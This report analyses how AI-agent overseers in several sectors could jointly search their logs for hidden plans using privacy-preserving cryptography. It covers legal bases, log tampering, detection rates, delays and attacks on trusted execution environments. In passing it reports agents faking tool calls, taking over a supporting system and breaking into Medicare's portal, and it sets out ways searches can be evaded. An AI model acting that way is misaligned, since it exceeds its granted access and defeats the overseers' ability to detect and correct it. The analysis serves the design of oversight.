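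The draft notes that a device's hardware identifier can identify the person who uses the device. The same reasoning would probably apply to the identifier of an agent that acts for one person. It might not apply to the identifier of an agent that manages a factory's stock, unless the agent's log also showed how particular employees worked.

The draft sets three tests for anonymity: no record is unique, nobody can link the records with other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual. Data that fail a test may still be anonymous after further analysis, but a linking key exists so that overseers can connect records. The agents that Query A returns would almost certainly be personal data for the overseers that hold their full records. A count might pass all three tests, but the overseers would still need a legal basis for computing it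 from personal data.

The rules may change. The draft guidelines are open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The National Law Review quotes a European Commission proposal under which information would not become personal for one organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, object that this would narrow the law further than the court did. If the proposal became law, independent server operators would have a stronger claim to be outside the GDPR, but the overseers would not.

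### The strict-necessity argument

If the GDPR applies, overseers need a reason that the law accepts. Arpaci and colleagues point out that privacy laws in several countries treat network addresses as identifying information, and that the exceptions for cybersecurity allow sharing only when it is strictly necessary. Their protocol finds the suspicious addresses without revealing the rest, so it is hard to argue that sending complete logs to one place in plain text is strictly necessary.

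The argument is plausible, but it only compares two ways of running the same search. A court could still find the search itself unnecessary or disproportionate, for example because it reveals something about 15,850 innocent agents a day to find at most ten hidden plans. The exceptions that Arpaci and colleagues mention concern network security, so they wouldn't automatically allow a health overseer and a banking overseer to look for fraud together.

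Ten days after adopting its draft on anonymisation, the EDPB (2026) called on the Commission to propose a legal basis for regulators with different responsibilities to exchange information, including confidential information. It cited its experience with other digital regulators and didn't mention joint computation or AI agents, but six sector overseers would also need a legal basis for such exchanges.

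### Article 75 as a model

Financial crime law offers the closest existing model. The European Union's *Exchange of information in the framework of partnerships for information sharing* (2024), which is Article 75 of its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, lets banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties share customer information with one another and with certain authorities. It applies from 10 July 2027. Several of its conditions could be copied for AI agents:

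- Members may share information only where strictly necessary for their anti-money-laundering duties.
- Before a partnership starts, supervisors check its safeguards and confirm that it has assessed the risks to people's data.
- Firms record every instance of sharing. Where supervisors think it necessary, the firms commission an independent audit.
- Firms assess the information themselves before they refuse a customer or end an account because of it.
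- Firms may share the output of AI or other algorithms only if the process had adequate human oversight.
- Members may pass information on only in listed cases, such as a report to a financial intelligence unit or a request from law enforcement.

The rule that each party must make its own assessment would be especially useful for AI agents. A match in Query A would give the cloud overseer a reason to check its own records, but the overseer could not suspend an agent just because two other sectors had seen it.

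Another condition would be difficult to combine with these protocols. Firms may share information about a customer only if the customer is linked to a higher risk or falls under certain special rules, or if the firm needs more information to assess the risk. Query A, however, takes every identifier in every log as input. If the protocol reveals nothing about an innocent agent, one could argue that the agent's information never meaningfully leaves its log. One could also argue that using a customer's data in a joint search is sharing, however well the computation hides the data. Article 75 doesn't explicitly settle whether such a search counts as sharing.

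The EDPB and the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority are writing joint guidelines, which may come out before the rules apply. They plan to consult the public on a draft in the first half of 2027. Practical experience is limited. In August 2026, DESILO (2026), which sells software based on homomorphic encryption, was still looking for a bank in Luxembourg to test its system before the deadline.

Even with good guidance, Article 75 wouldn't cover the six overseers, because it is limited to firms with anti-money-laundering duties and the authorities that deal with money laundering. A cloud or telecoms overseer wouldn't qualify just because a suspected launderer's agent had rented a server or bought a phone number. AI agents would need a separate law, and lawmakers would have to define its purpose more narrowly than "finding hidden plans", which could cover almost anything.

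### Guessed, missing and altered entries

Legal permission and a secure protocol don't make the logs accurate. An overseer that wants to investigate an agent could add the agent's identifier to its own list even though the agent never appeared in its sector. With two-party private set intersection (PSI), a match would then show that the agent is in the other overseer's log. Arpaci and colleagues acknowledge that PSI remains open to this attack, called input substitution, even when the protocol is secure against malicious parties.

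A threshold makes guessing less informative. If a match requires three overseers to hold the same identifier, an overseer that adds a guessed identifier learns only whether at least two others hold it. But if two overseers collude and both add it, one genuine entry from a third is enough to produce a match.

Omitted entries can instead hide a real plan. A cloud firm might delete the records of a customer whose fraud it should have noticed, or an overseer might leave out a politically connected company. If a plan touches exactly three sectors, removing it from one log hides it from Query A. The other overseers would see no error, because the log would look the same if the event had never happened.

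In the third case, the overseer is honest but the agent has changed the log, so the overseer unknowingly contributes false data. This could happen if the agent writes its own log or gains control of the system that stores it. OpenAI's agents have already faked tool calls and taken over a supporting system.

| Protection | Guessed identifier | Omitted entry | Entry altered by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
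| Security against malicious parties | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Signatures from the service that saw the event | Detected, unless the service helps | Not detected | Detected, unless the agent can use the service's key |
| Commitments at logging time, with zero-knowledge proofs | Detected if added later | Detected if removed later | Detected if changed later |

Malicious security can still force a party to fix its input before learning anything about the others' inputs, and to use the same input with every partner. Li and colleagues also describe stronger versions, in which a party can't keep the result to itself, and its quitting doesn't stop the others from getting it.

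Traceability can also discourage false entries, though it doesn't help with omissions. Yang and colleagues argue that when participants are accountable for what they contribute to a joint decision, others need to know who contributed each matching item. If the banking overseer had to show the original record behind each match, it would have more trouble explaining an invented entry.

### Signed entries

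A signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a cloud firm signed a record of each server rental when the rental happened, the cloud overseer could not invent a rental without the firm's private key. A protocol that accepted only signed entries would prevent most guessing.

The signature proves that someone with the key signed exactly this record, but not that the rental took place. The firm could sign a false record, or an agent that had broken into the firm could use its key to sign one. Signatures also can't show that a record is missing, although a firm could number its signed records so that a gap would be noticeable.

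A signature is more convincing if it comes from an organisation with no reason to lie. When someone pays for a server rental by card, the bank and the cloud firm each record the payment. An agent that controlled the cloud firm's log would also have to change the bank's to make the two agree. Comparing the logs could expose missing entries too, because a card payment for a server in the bank's log should match a rental in the cloud firm's.

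### Commitments made at logging time

The cloud overseer makes a commitment to an entry by hashing it together with a long random number and publishing the hash. Nobody can read the entry from the hash, and the overseer can't later claim that the hash belongs to a different entry. The random number prevents anyone from hashing guesses and comparing the results, the attack that makes hashed phone numbers unsafe.

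Overseers can publish a single hash instead of one for every entry. To build this Merkle tree, they hash each entry, then hash the results in pairs until only one hash, called the root, is left. Changing any entry changes the root. For 100,000 entries, an overseer can prove that one of them is in the tree by revealing 17 other hashes, or 544 bytes.

Suppose each overseer sends a new root to the other five every hour. If the cloud overseer deletes an entry a week later, the remaining entries no longer produce the old root. The commitment proves what the log contained when the root was sent, but not that the contents were true or complete. Someone could also change an entry before the next root is sent. More frequent commitments leave less time for this and take little extra work.

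### Zero-knowledge proofs

The other overseers would have to see the log to check a commitment directly. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else.

The earlier PSI example provides a small case. The cloud overseer's secret power was 3, which turned 4 into 18 modulo 23. It can prove that it knows this power without revealing it:

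1. The cloud overseer picks a random number, 5, and sends 4⁵, which leaves 12.
2. The banking overseer replies with a random challenge, 4.
3. The cloud overseer computes 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. Powers of 4 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so it can subtract 11 and send 6.
4. The banking overseer checks that 4⁶ equals 12 × 18⁴. Both leave 2, so it accepts the proof.

Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare a correct reply to only one challenge. They would succeed once in 11 attempts with these small numbers, and practically never with numbers of realistic size. The exchange doesn't reveal the secret, because anyone could produce an equally convincing record by choosing the challenge and the reply first and then working out the opening number. A simulator produces the same kind of fake record in the definition of security.

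Cryptographers can build proofs like this for any statement that a program can check. The cloud overseer could prove that its PSI input contains exactly the identifiers of all agents with a server rental under yesterday's root. The proof would fail if the overseer added a guessed identifier or left out an embarrassing customer. Proofs about long lists take far more computation than the short example, and nobody appears to have measured how much they would take for agent logs. The overseers could reduce the computation by requesting proofs only on randomly chosen days, provided that nobody knew the days in advance.

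None of these tools can correct an entry that was false when the overseer committed to it. Guarding against such entries requires a record from a place the agent can't reach, such as the external recorder that Bühler and colleagues built or the logs of the organisations the agent deals with. An agent shouldn't be able to write to the log that overseers use to check it, and the system that sends the hourly root shouldn't share credentials with the system that runs the agent.

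## How many plans would be caught, and how many false alarms raised

A search for hidden plans can fail by missing real ones or by flagging innocent agents. Recall is the share of real plans that the search flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. If ten agents have hidden plans and the overseers flag 100 agents, including eight of those ten, recall is 80% and precision is 8%. The two figures should be read together, because flagging every agent would raise recall to 100%.

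### Where plans are lost

A search can miss a plan because the logs don't record it in a form that anyone can match, because the query doesn't fit it, or because the privacy method loses a match that the same query would have found in pooled logs. Overall recall is the product of the shares of plans retained at each stage.

Suppose 90% of the entries in each log have a usable linking key. Query A, which looks for identifiers that appear in at least three logs, then finds 73% (0.9³) of the plans that touch exactly three sectors. It finds 95% of those that touch four, because three usable entries are still enough if the fourth is missing. If only 70% of entries have a usable key, these figures fall to 34% and 65%. The 90% and 70% are invented, but many agents share credentials and many logs omit identifiers, so the loss at this stage could easily be the largest.

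The choice of query also limits which plans can be caught. Query A can't find a plan that involves only two sectors, and Query B finds only plans that involve a server rental, a phone number and a payment account, in that order.

Exact privacy methods catch practically as many plans as the same query on pooled logs. Over-threshold PSI practically never misses a match, and MPC gives the same answer as pooled data apart from rounding. Detection rates from studies that pooled logs without cryptography therefore also apply to the same query under an exact protocol. Approximate methods miss more. The locality-sensitive hashing described earlier missed 17% of closely similar pairs, and adding noise to hide whether an agent was in any one log caused 30% of the plans in exactly three sectors to be missed.

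If the logs preserve 73% of plans in exactly three sectors and the query fits 80% of those, an exact protocol would find 58% of all such plans. The added noise would lower that to 41%.

### The CANARIE rule and its two 95% figures

The rule that Arpaci and colleagues computed privately flags an outside address that contacts at least three participating institutions. It comes from Soteria, a detection system that the CANARIE programme uses and that Zabarah, Naman and colleagues describe in *An Approach for Detecting Multi-Institution Attacks*. Arpaci and colleagues say the rule has 95% recall, but the original study didn't measure its recall. It does report two other results, both 95%.

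Zabarah and colleagues estimated the rule's precision using data from 52 institutions over six days in January 2022, with more than 15.5 billion connections and 12 million outside addresses. Nobody had marked which addresses belonged to attackers, and public lists of malicious addresses were unreliable, because an address may have changed hands since it was reported and many attackers are never reported. The researchers therefore took a random sample of 387 addresses that had contacted three or more institutions and inspected their activity by hand. They judged 369 to be attackers and 18 to be harmless, a precision of 95%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

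The other figure is the recall of a forecast. After this check, Zabarah and colleagues counted every address that crossed the threshold as an attacker, then tested whether Soteria could use a few three-hour windows of traffic to predict which addresses would cross it in the next 24 hours. It predicted more than 95% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the others. These results show how well Soteria predicts which addresses will cross its own threshold. The rule's recall against all real attackers remains unknown, because an attacker that contacted only one or two institutions isn't counted as missed.

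Soteria's developers also acknowledge two gaps. It ignores domain name servers and the exit points of Tor, a network that hides many users behind shared addresses, because these produced too many false positives, though some could still be attackers. And when an attacker uses several addresses, Soteria treats each one separately and misses the full extent of the attack. Overseers of AI agents would face similar problems when an assistant's users all share one identity, like users behind a Tor exit point, or when a plan is divided among several agents, like an attack from several addresses.

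The hourly batches in Arpaci and colleagues' test can also miss slow attackers that Soteria would catch, because Soteria counts every institution an address has contacted since it first appeared. Nobody has reported how many attackers the batches would miss.

### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, compared narrow and wide views of the same payments in *Project Aurora* (2023). The project used two months of artificial data on 155,250 people and businesses with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. The project team planted two kinds of money laundering in the data: passing money through layers of accounts in different places, and splitting cash into deposits small enough to avoid reporting limits.

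The team ran its detectors on payments from one institution, one country, or all six countries. The detectors were a set of fixed rules and four machine learning models. The best was a graph neural network, which learns from the connections between accounts as well as each account's activity. The team then ran the three strongest models on data with privacy protection.

| What the detector could use | Method | Launderers found |
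|---|---|---|
| One institution's payments | Fixed rules | Up to 25% |
| One institution's payments | Machine learning | More than twice as many |
| All payments, without privacy protection | Graph neural network | About 80% |
| All payments, encrypted and with noise | Best model | About 75% |
| Each country's payments, encrypted and with noise, plus joint training | Best model | About 70% |
| Each country's payments, encrypted and with noise | Best model | About 60% |
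| One institution's payments, plus joint training | Best model | Slightly below 70% |

The share of launderers caught rose from 25% to about 80% through a combination of pooling data across institutions and using a better detector. Machine learning caught more than half the launderers even when applied to one institution's data at a time, so perhaps half of the improvement required no sharing.

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of privacy protection fairly well, and shows a loss of about five percentage points. The team first tried to encrypt everything with homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted transactions were too large to process, even on distributed machines with up to 70 GB of memory. It then encrypted only the identifying details and added noise to the payment data. The noise probably caused most of the loss, because encryption alone would hardly change the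 values. The team didn't test PSI or MPC, which could have avoided the noise.

In joint training, or federated learning, each institution trains a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. This helped institutions recognise more launderers among their own customers, but it didn't connect those customers into a network. That limitation would be serious for cross-sector plans, because a cloud overseer with a jointly trained model might get better at recognising suspicious server rentals but still wouldn't see the phone numbers and payment accounts that went with them.

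BIS reports that, compared with fixed rules at single institutions, the encrypted view of all payments cut false alarms by 80%, and joint training alone cut them by 40%. The workload can't be calculated from these percentages, since an 80% reduction could leave 20 false alarms or 20,000.

The artificial data also made laundering easier to detect than it would be in real payments. No fields were missing, every institution used the same format, and no laundering scheme lasted more than 14 days. The project team assumed that launderers' habits don't change. BIS recommends large pilots with real data, run alongside existing systems. It also warns that payments alone can't reveal every kind of laundering. Investigators may need invoices and shipping records to detect money moved through overpriced or underpriced goods.

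### Claims from Swift and Incode

In September 2025, Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, announced the results of a year of experiments with 13 international banks, according to Payment Expert's *Swift pilots AI fraud shield as banks look for united defence* (2025). In one experiment, the participants jointly trained a model on ten million artificial transactions. Swift reports that this model was twice as effective at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data.

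"Twice as effective" could mean that recall rose from 5% to 10% or from 45% to 90%. The result also concerns known frauds, so it provides little evidence about new ones. Swift planned to use real transactions in the next phase, according to TechIntelPro's *Swift AI trials double fraud detection through cross border collaboration*.

Incode, which sells biometric identity checks, runs TrustGraph, a network that uses MPC to compare signs of fraud across banks and other firms. Biometric Update's *Incode’s new network for anonymized fraud signals boosts detection by 53%* reports that in live use, across 12.2 million sessions, early participants found up to 53% more fraud cases than with their existing models. This is Incode's own figure, and "up to" suggests that most participants gained less. Incode doesn't give the starting recall, so the increase could be from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 92%.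 It also gives no precision or false-alarm rate.

Some of TrustGraph's advantages wouldn't carry over to agents. Incode's chief executive gives the example of someone linked to fraud by one institution who then appears at another under a different name. Every step of a cross-sector plan may look ordinary, so there may be no earlier warning to share. A person's biometric data also stay the same when their name and documents change, whereas an operator can replace an agent completely.

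### Fifteen thousand false alarms a day

None of these tests used logs from AI agents, let alone logs from several sectors. The closest studies, by Isak and Dressman and by Iyer, didn't spread plans across organisations. None of the published work discussed here measures how many cross-sector plans overseers would find, though a suitable test may exist elsewhere.

The CANARIE result is a poor guide to agents because it depends on how honest outsiders behave. In that data, 2.7 million of the 12 million outside addresses contacted several institutions, and nearly all the sampled addresses that had contacted three or more were attackers. Arpaci and colleagues explain that outsiders seldom have a good reason to open connections to an institution's internal machines, except to reach a public service such as a website. But an honest agent may deal with three sectors for an ordinary task.

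The six-overseer example shows what this does to precision. Let *π* be the share of agents with hidden plans, *r* the recall and *f* the share of innocent agents that the query flags. Then

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In the example, *π* is one in 100,000, or ten agents in a million. Query A flags 1.585% of innocent agents, which is about 15,850 a day. If it catches 9.5 of the ten plans on average, precision is 9.5/15,859.5, or 0.06%. Investigators would have to examine about 1,670 agents for each real plan they found. At ten minutes per agent, checking one day's flags would take 330 people a full working day.

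The example's figures are all invented, and the 95% recall copies the CANARIE figure for convenience. Precision depends as much on the number of plans as on the query. If 1,000 of the million agents had hidden plans, the same query would have a precision of almost 6%.

If each day were independent of the last, Query A would flag 38% of innocent agents at least once in 30 days. The actual share would probably be lower, because the same busy agents would be flagged repeatedly. The overseers could exempt agents they had already checked, but Soteria's treatment of Tor shows the risk of exemptions. If the overseers exempted a popular assistant because it produced too many false alarms, anyone with a plan could use that assistant to avoid detection.

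### Why a higher threshold may not help

Raising the threshold should reduce false alarms, but it could also let more plans go undetected. To estimate this effect, suppose that, on average, 0.5 of the ten plans touch two sectors, 4.5 touch three, 3 touch four, 1.5 touch five and 0.5 touch all six.

The result depends heavily on the example's assumption that an agent's appearances in different logs are independent. In the last two columns of the table, one agent in ten is instead a general-purpose assistant with a 55% chance of appearing in each log, and the rest have a 5% chance. Each log still contains about 100,000 agents.

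| Threshold | Plans caught | Innocent agents flagged, all alike | Precision | Innocent agents flagged, one in ten an assistant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logs | 10 | 114,265 | 0.009% | 122,600 | 0.008% |
| 3 logs | 9.5 | 15,850 | 0.06% | 76,500 | 0.012% |
| 4 logs | 5 | 1,270 | 0.4% | 44,200 | 0.011% |
| 5 logs | 2 | 55 | 3.5% | 16,400 | 0.012% |
| 6 logs | 0.5 | 1 | 33% | 2,800 | 0.018% |

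If all innocent agents behave alike, a higher threshold increases precision but reduces recall. With a threshold of five, the overseers would have only 57 agents to check, but they would miss eight of the ten plans.

If some agents are general-purpose assistants, raising the threshold mostly means missing more plans. Raising it from three logs to five reduces recall from 95% to 20% and leaves precision at 0.012%, because the assistants cross the higher threshold about as readily as the plans do. Real agents are probably closer to this case, since people use assistants for their ability to deal with many services. The exact numbers depend on invented proportions, but counting sectors can't work well if the most useful honest agents touch the most sectors.

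### What a more specific query buys

Query B checks the kind, order and timing of an agent's actions, so it should flag far fewer innocent agents than a count of sectors would. If it flagged only one in a thousand of the 15,850 innocent agents that Query A flags, and still caught the same 9.5 plans, there would be about 16 false alarms a day and precision would rise from 0.06% to about 37%. Investigators could check all 25 or so flagged agents in about four hours.

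With MPC, nobody would learn which 15,850 agents had appeared in three logs.

The one-in-a-thousand figure is also invented, but a rough calculation makes it less arbitrary. In the original example, about 1,000 innocent agents appear by chance in the cloud, telecoms and banking logs on the same day. Suppose each acts once in each sector, at random times. One in six would act in the right order, and about 16% of those would do so within six hours. That leaves about 26 agents, and only some of them would have rented a server, obtained a phone number and opened an account.

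Honest agents don't act at random, though. If 100 agents a day followed the same sequence within six hours for honest businesses, such as new call centres, Query B would flag them all.

A second problem is that few plans may fit the query. The overseers could write more queries, but each would flag some additional innocent agents. The table assumes that each of 20 queries flags about 16 innocent agents that no other query flags.

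| Search | Plans caught | Innocent agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query A | 9.5 | 15,850 | 0.06% |
| Query B, if it fits all 9.5 plans | 9.5 | 16 | 37% |
| The same, plus 100 honest businesses | 9.5 | 116 | 8% |
| Query B, if it fits only three plans | 3 | 16 | 16% |
| Twenty such queries, which together fit all 9.5 plans | 9.5 | 317 | 3% |

Even the last row is about 50 times more precise than Query A, and 327 agents a day is a manageable number for a team of seven. But this works only if someone has thought of all 20 patterns in advance.

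### Setting thresholds when nobody may look

Zabarah and colleagues could check their rule because analysts had access to the logs. Under a private protocol, overseers would know little about agents below the threshold, so they would have to choose it without the usual trial and error.

The overseers could start by using an MPC protocol to count how many agents appear in exactly one log, two logs and so on, with a little noise added to protect individuals. In the example, they would see about 14,580 agents in exactly three logs, 1,215 in four and 54 in five. They could then choose a threshold that produced no more flags than their staff could investigate. They could also tell whether general-purpose assistants made up a large share of the agents, because far more agents than expected would then appear in five or six logs. But they couldn't tell from the counts how many plans a threshold would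 miss.

Investigators could estimate precision from a sample of flagged agents if the overseers that held the full records agreed to inspect them. A sample of 387 addresses was enough in the CANARIE study because nearly all were attackers. But 387 agents flagged by Query A would include only 0.2 real plans on average, so the investigators would most likely find none. They would then know only that precision was probably below 0.8%, and couldn't tell whether the query was finding any real plans.

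Measuring recall is harder still, because investigators would have to find plans that the query missed. If Query A missed one plan in every two million agents, a random sample would need about two million agents to contain one such plan.

Planting harmless imitation plans is a more practical test. The overseers could run 100 of them through real services and count how many the query flagged. If it flagged 95, its true recall for plans of this kind would probably be between 89% and 98%. The test would include misses caused by absent keys or mismatched formats, which a test on artificial logs might overlook. But the testers choose the plans, and if they also wrote the query, they might plant only plans they had already thought of.

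Investigators also have to recognise a plan from the records. An analyst can often tell from connection records that an address is scanning for weaknesses. But an agent's records may show only a server rental, a phone number and a payment account, whether it works for a fraudster or a legitimate business. Investigators might have to contact the operator or wait for harm to occur to find out whether a flag was correct.

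### Plans with no precedent

The most specific searches are the least likely to find a new kind of plan. Swift tested its model on known frauds, and TrustGraph's main example starts with someone already linked to fraud. In Project Aurora, the strongest models learned from labelled examples of the same two kinds of money laundering they later had to find.

BIS also tested one model that needed no labels, an isolation forest, which looks for accounts that are easy to separate from the rest. Models with labels did better overall, and the isolation forest gained relatively little from a wider view of the payments. BIS attributes this mainly to not tuning each model individually, so a tuned model might gain more. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about combining logs and simply searching for anything unusual.

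Unusual behaviour is also common among innocent agents when ordinary actions can be combined in many ways. Suppose each log distinguishes 20 kinds of action, and an agent does one thing in each of three sectors. There are 20 groups of three sectors and 8,000 combinations of actions in each, or 160,000 possibilities. If the 14,580 innocent agents that appear in exactly three logs chose among these at random, about 91% of them would have a combination that no other agent had that day.

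Comparing each agent with a year of past records wouldn't solve this, because each combination would have appeared about 33 times on average by then, including the one that a new plan used. Real agents repeat popular combinations far more often, so rare ones would be fewer and more informative. But with ten plans among a million agents, innocent agents with rare combinations would outnumber the plans even if they were a small share of all agents.

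Query A is the most general search of the three because it assumes nothing about what a plan consists of. It could therefore flag an unprecedented plan, but it would also flag thousands of innocent agents, and the result wouldn't show which agents were part of the plan. Overseers with separate logs also couldn't simply browse the flagged agents' combined records for an unexpected connection.

After someone discovers a new kind of plan, the overseers can write a query for it and run it on older logs to look for earlier cases. This works only if they have kept those logs and recorded the necessary details.

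## Speed and cost of the methods, compared with simpler arrangements

An overseer that finds a plan after the agent has completed it can help investigators but can't prevent the harm. Computing time is only one of five parts of the delay:

total delay = logging + batch window + computation + human review + authority to act

Logging delay is the time an entry takes to reach the overseer's log. The batch window is the wait until the overseers next run their search. After the computation, a person has to review the result, and someone with authority has to suspend the agent, freeze the account or order the release of records.

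Suppose an agent opens a payment account at 10:05, which completes a match. The overseers search in hourly batches, so the batch closes at 11:00. Entries can take ten minutes to arrive, so the overseers wait until 11:10 to start. The computation takes three minutes, about the average in the CANARIE test, and the result arrives at 11:13, 68 minutes after the action. Faster cryptography could save at most three of those minutes. With a batch every ten minutes, the result would arrive at 10:23.

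People usually take longer than either. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports a survey of 600 corporate security chiefs by Trellix, a security vendor. The chiefs, most of whom count AI agents as insiders, estimated that detecting an insider incident takes about seven hours and responding takes another eight. These estimates are for firms acting on their own systems, without needing another sector's permission.

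| Part of the delay | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 10 minutes | Assumed |
| Batch window | 30 minutes | Average wait with hourly batches |
| Computation | 3 minutes | CANARIE average |
| Human review and response | 8 hours | Trellix survey |
| Authority to obtain another sector's records | 24 hours | Assumed |

The total is almost 33 hours, and the computation takes about 0.15% of that. Query C is an exception, because its computation can take hours or days and could easily be the longest part.

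### Agents that finish within hours

Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* summarises a campaign that Google's threat intelligence group describes from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents there. In less than six hours, they planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of third-party credentials. The agents ran the scanning, fixed problems as they arose and switched network addresses without human help.

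A firm that took seven hours to detect this campaign would have done so only after it ended. Hourly batches could in principle have raised an alarm while it was running, but an eight-hour response would still have come too late. Many firms may be slower than that. In a ServiceNow poll reported in ITPro's *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, only 36% of security leaders said they could contain an incident within 24 hours.

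Human attackers can also move quickly. Arpaci and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Risk Analytics, which found that over 40% of attacks on institutions spread to a second institution within an hour, and 75% within a day. With an hourly search, a warning would often reach the second institution too late, but it could still reach later ones in time.

To respond within minutes, overseers would need advance permission for automatic steps, such as holding a new payment account for a few hours. If Query A triggered such holds, they would affect thousands of innocent agents a day. Automatic holds therefore seem defensible only if they are short, easy to reverse, and triggered by narrow queries like Query B.

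The Google case also shows how a fast search could miss its target. An agent that keeps changing its network address may contact three institutions from three different addresses, so no address would reach a threshold of three in over-threshold PSI. The attacker also worked from the victim's cloud systems, so the traffic came from a legitimate organisation's addresses. An overseer that exempted well-known organisations to reduce false alarms would have exempted this traffic.

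Google's group has not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets. People still make some of the decisions, which may slow many attacks.

### Incidents that surface after months

Incidents involving AI agents currently take far longer to become public than any of these searches would take to run. Manifold Security, an AI security company, keeps a ledger of publicly reported cases in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger listed 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and the disclosure. The ledger can't include undisclosed incidents, so the typical delay may be longer.

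In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

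| Step | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the break-in internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| The agency notices the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the case | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

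OpenAI found the break-in during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed an address for tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but said an investigation would examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the break-in.

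Private set intersection would probably not have helped much. If OpenAI and the agency had compared identifiers every day, they would have learned that an OpenAI agent had visited a public statistics portal, which is ordinary for an agent researching medical spending. The important information was in the content of its requests, which either organisation could have examined in its own log. The case is therefore strong evidence that organisations can be slow to find and report incidents, but weak evidence that they need joint computation.

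Such delays can also last longer than organizations keep their logs. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga describes 90 days as a typical retention period. The Australian agency was still reviewing its logs on 18 September, 91 days after the break-in, when the relevant entries would already have been gone under 90-day retention.

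### The three methods on the three queries

The table below compares the methods on the six-overseer example. All run times and data volumes are estimates that combine measurements from different systems, and they could be several times too high or too low. "Detection lost" means plans that a method misses but the same query would have found in pooled logs. Every row assumes that the parties follow the protocol.

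| Query and method | Can it answer? | Run time | Data sent | Trust assumption | Detection lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, PSI | Yes | 0.4 seconds for the aggregator | 48 MB per overseer | Aggregator colludes with no overseer | Practically none |
| A, MPC | Yes | 6 seconds locally, 25 over a wide-area network | 5 GB between servers | No two of three servers collude | None |
| A, HE | Yes, with a numbered register of agents | Half a second, probably more with a joint key | 100 MB per overseer | At least one overseer guards its piece of the key | Agents missing from the register |
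| B, PSI | Partly, without the order of events | Under 1 second for the aggregator | Up to 290 MB per overseer | Aggregator colludes with no overseer | Some plans that take five to six hours |
| B, MPC | Yes | 1 minute locally, 5 over a wide-area network | 100 GB between servers | No two of three servers collude | None |
| B, HE | In principle | No sound basis for an estimate | No sound basis for an estimate | At least one overseer guards its piece of the key | None |
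| C, PSI | No | | | | All |
| C, MPC | Yes | 2 hours locally | 30 TB between servers | No two of three servers collude | None |
| C, HE | Yes | More than 9 hours on one graphics card | 8 GB per encrypted log, plus results | Neither overseer in a pair sees the raw scores | Some pairs near the cut-off |

The MPC data volumes come from counting messages. Comparing two 64-bit numbers takes seven rounds, and each of the three servers sends 8 bytes per round, for a total of 168 bytes per comparison. Query B needs roughly 600 million comparisons, including those for sorting, which produce about 100 GB of traffic. Query C compares 10 billion scores with the cut-off for each of the 15 pairs of logs. These comparisons produce about 25 TB, and computing the similarity scores accounts for most of the rest of that query's traffic.

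PSI is the natural choice for Query A because it sends the least data and needs no common register. MPC is the only one of the three methods that is practical for Query B. Sending a hundred gigabytes takes a few minutes on the fast wide-area network in the CryptDough tests, but would take more than two hours if all of it went through an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits per second. Homomorphic encryption has no clear advantage here, though it is useful for looking up a short watchlist in a very long log.

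### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that processes data out of reach of the machine's operator. The overseers could send their logs to one, which would run any approved query on the combined data. Before sending anything, each overseer has to check that the machine is genuine and runs the right program. This check is called attestation:

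1. The processor holds a secret signing key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the TEE loads a program, the processor computes a hash of it. The program also creates an encryption key pair inside the TEE.
3. The overseer sends a fresh random number. The processor signs this number together with the program's hash and the new public key.
4. The overseer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it has approved. If both are right, it encrypts its log with the public key, so that only the program inside the TEE can read it.

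The random number prevents the operator from replaying an old answer. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it has mistakes.

TEEs are fast because the processor works on unencrypted data and encrypts it only when it leaves the chip for memory. The slowdown is often around 10% or less, though programs that move a lot of data can slow down more. Query B would therefore take a second or two. Some graphics cards also support TEEs, so the overseers could run a language model over the combined logs, which is far from practical with MPC.

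The main weakness is that secrecy depends on the hardware. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published WireTap, an attack that places a device between an Intel processor and its memory, using equipment that cost about $1,000. The encryption always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext, so the researchers could recognise repeated values and work out the processor's signing key. With that key, an attacker can forge attestations and so trick overseers into sending their logs to a machine that doesn't protect them.

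The same group soon extended the attack to newer memory and to current Intel and AMD machines. Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and British universities in the same year, used a device that cost about $50. Intel and AMD don't design these TEEs to withstand physical attacks. StackWarp, which researchers at the German institute CISPA published in January 2026, needs no physical access. It lets someone with administrator control of the host interfere with protected programs on unpatched AMD processors.

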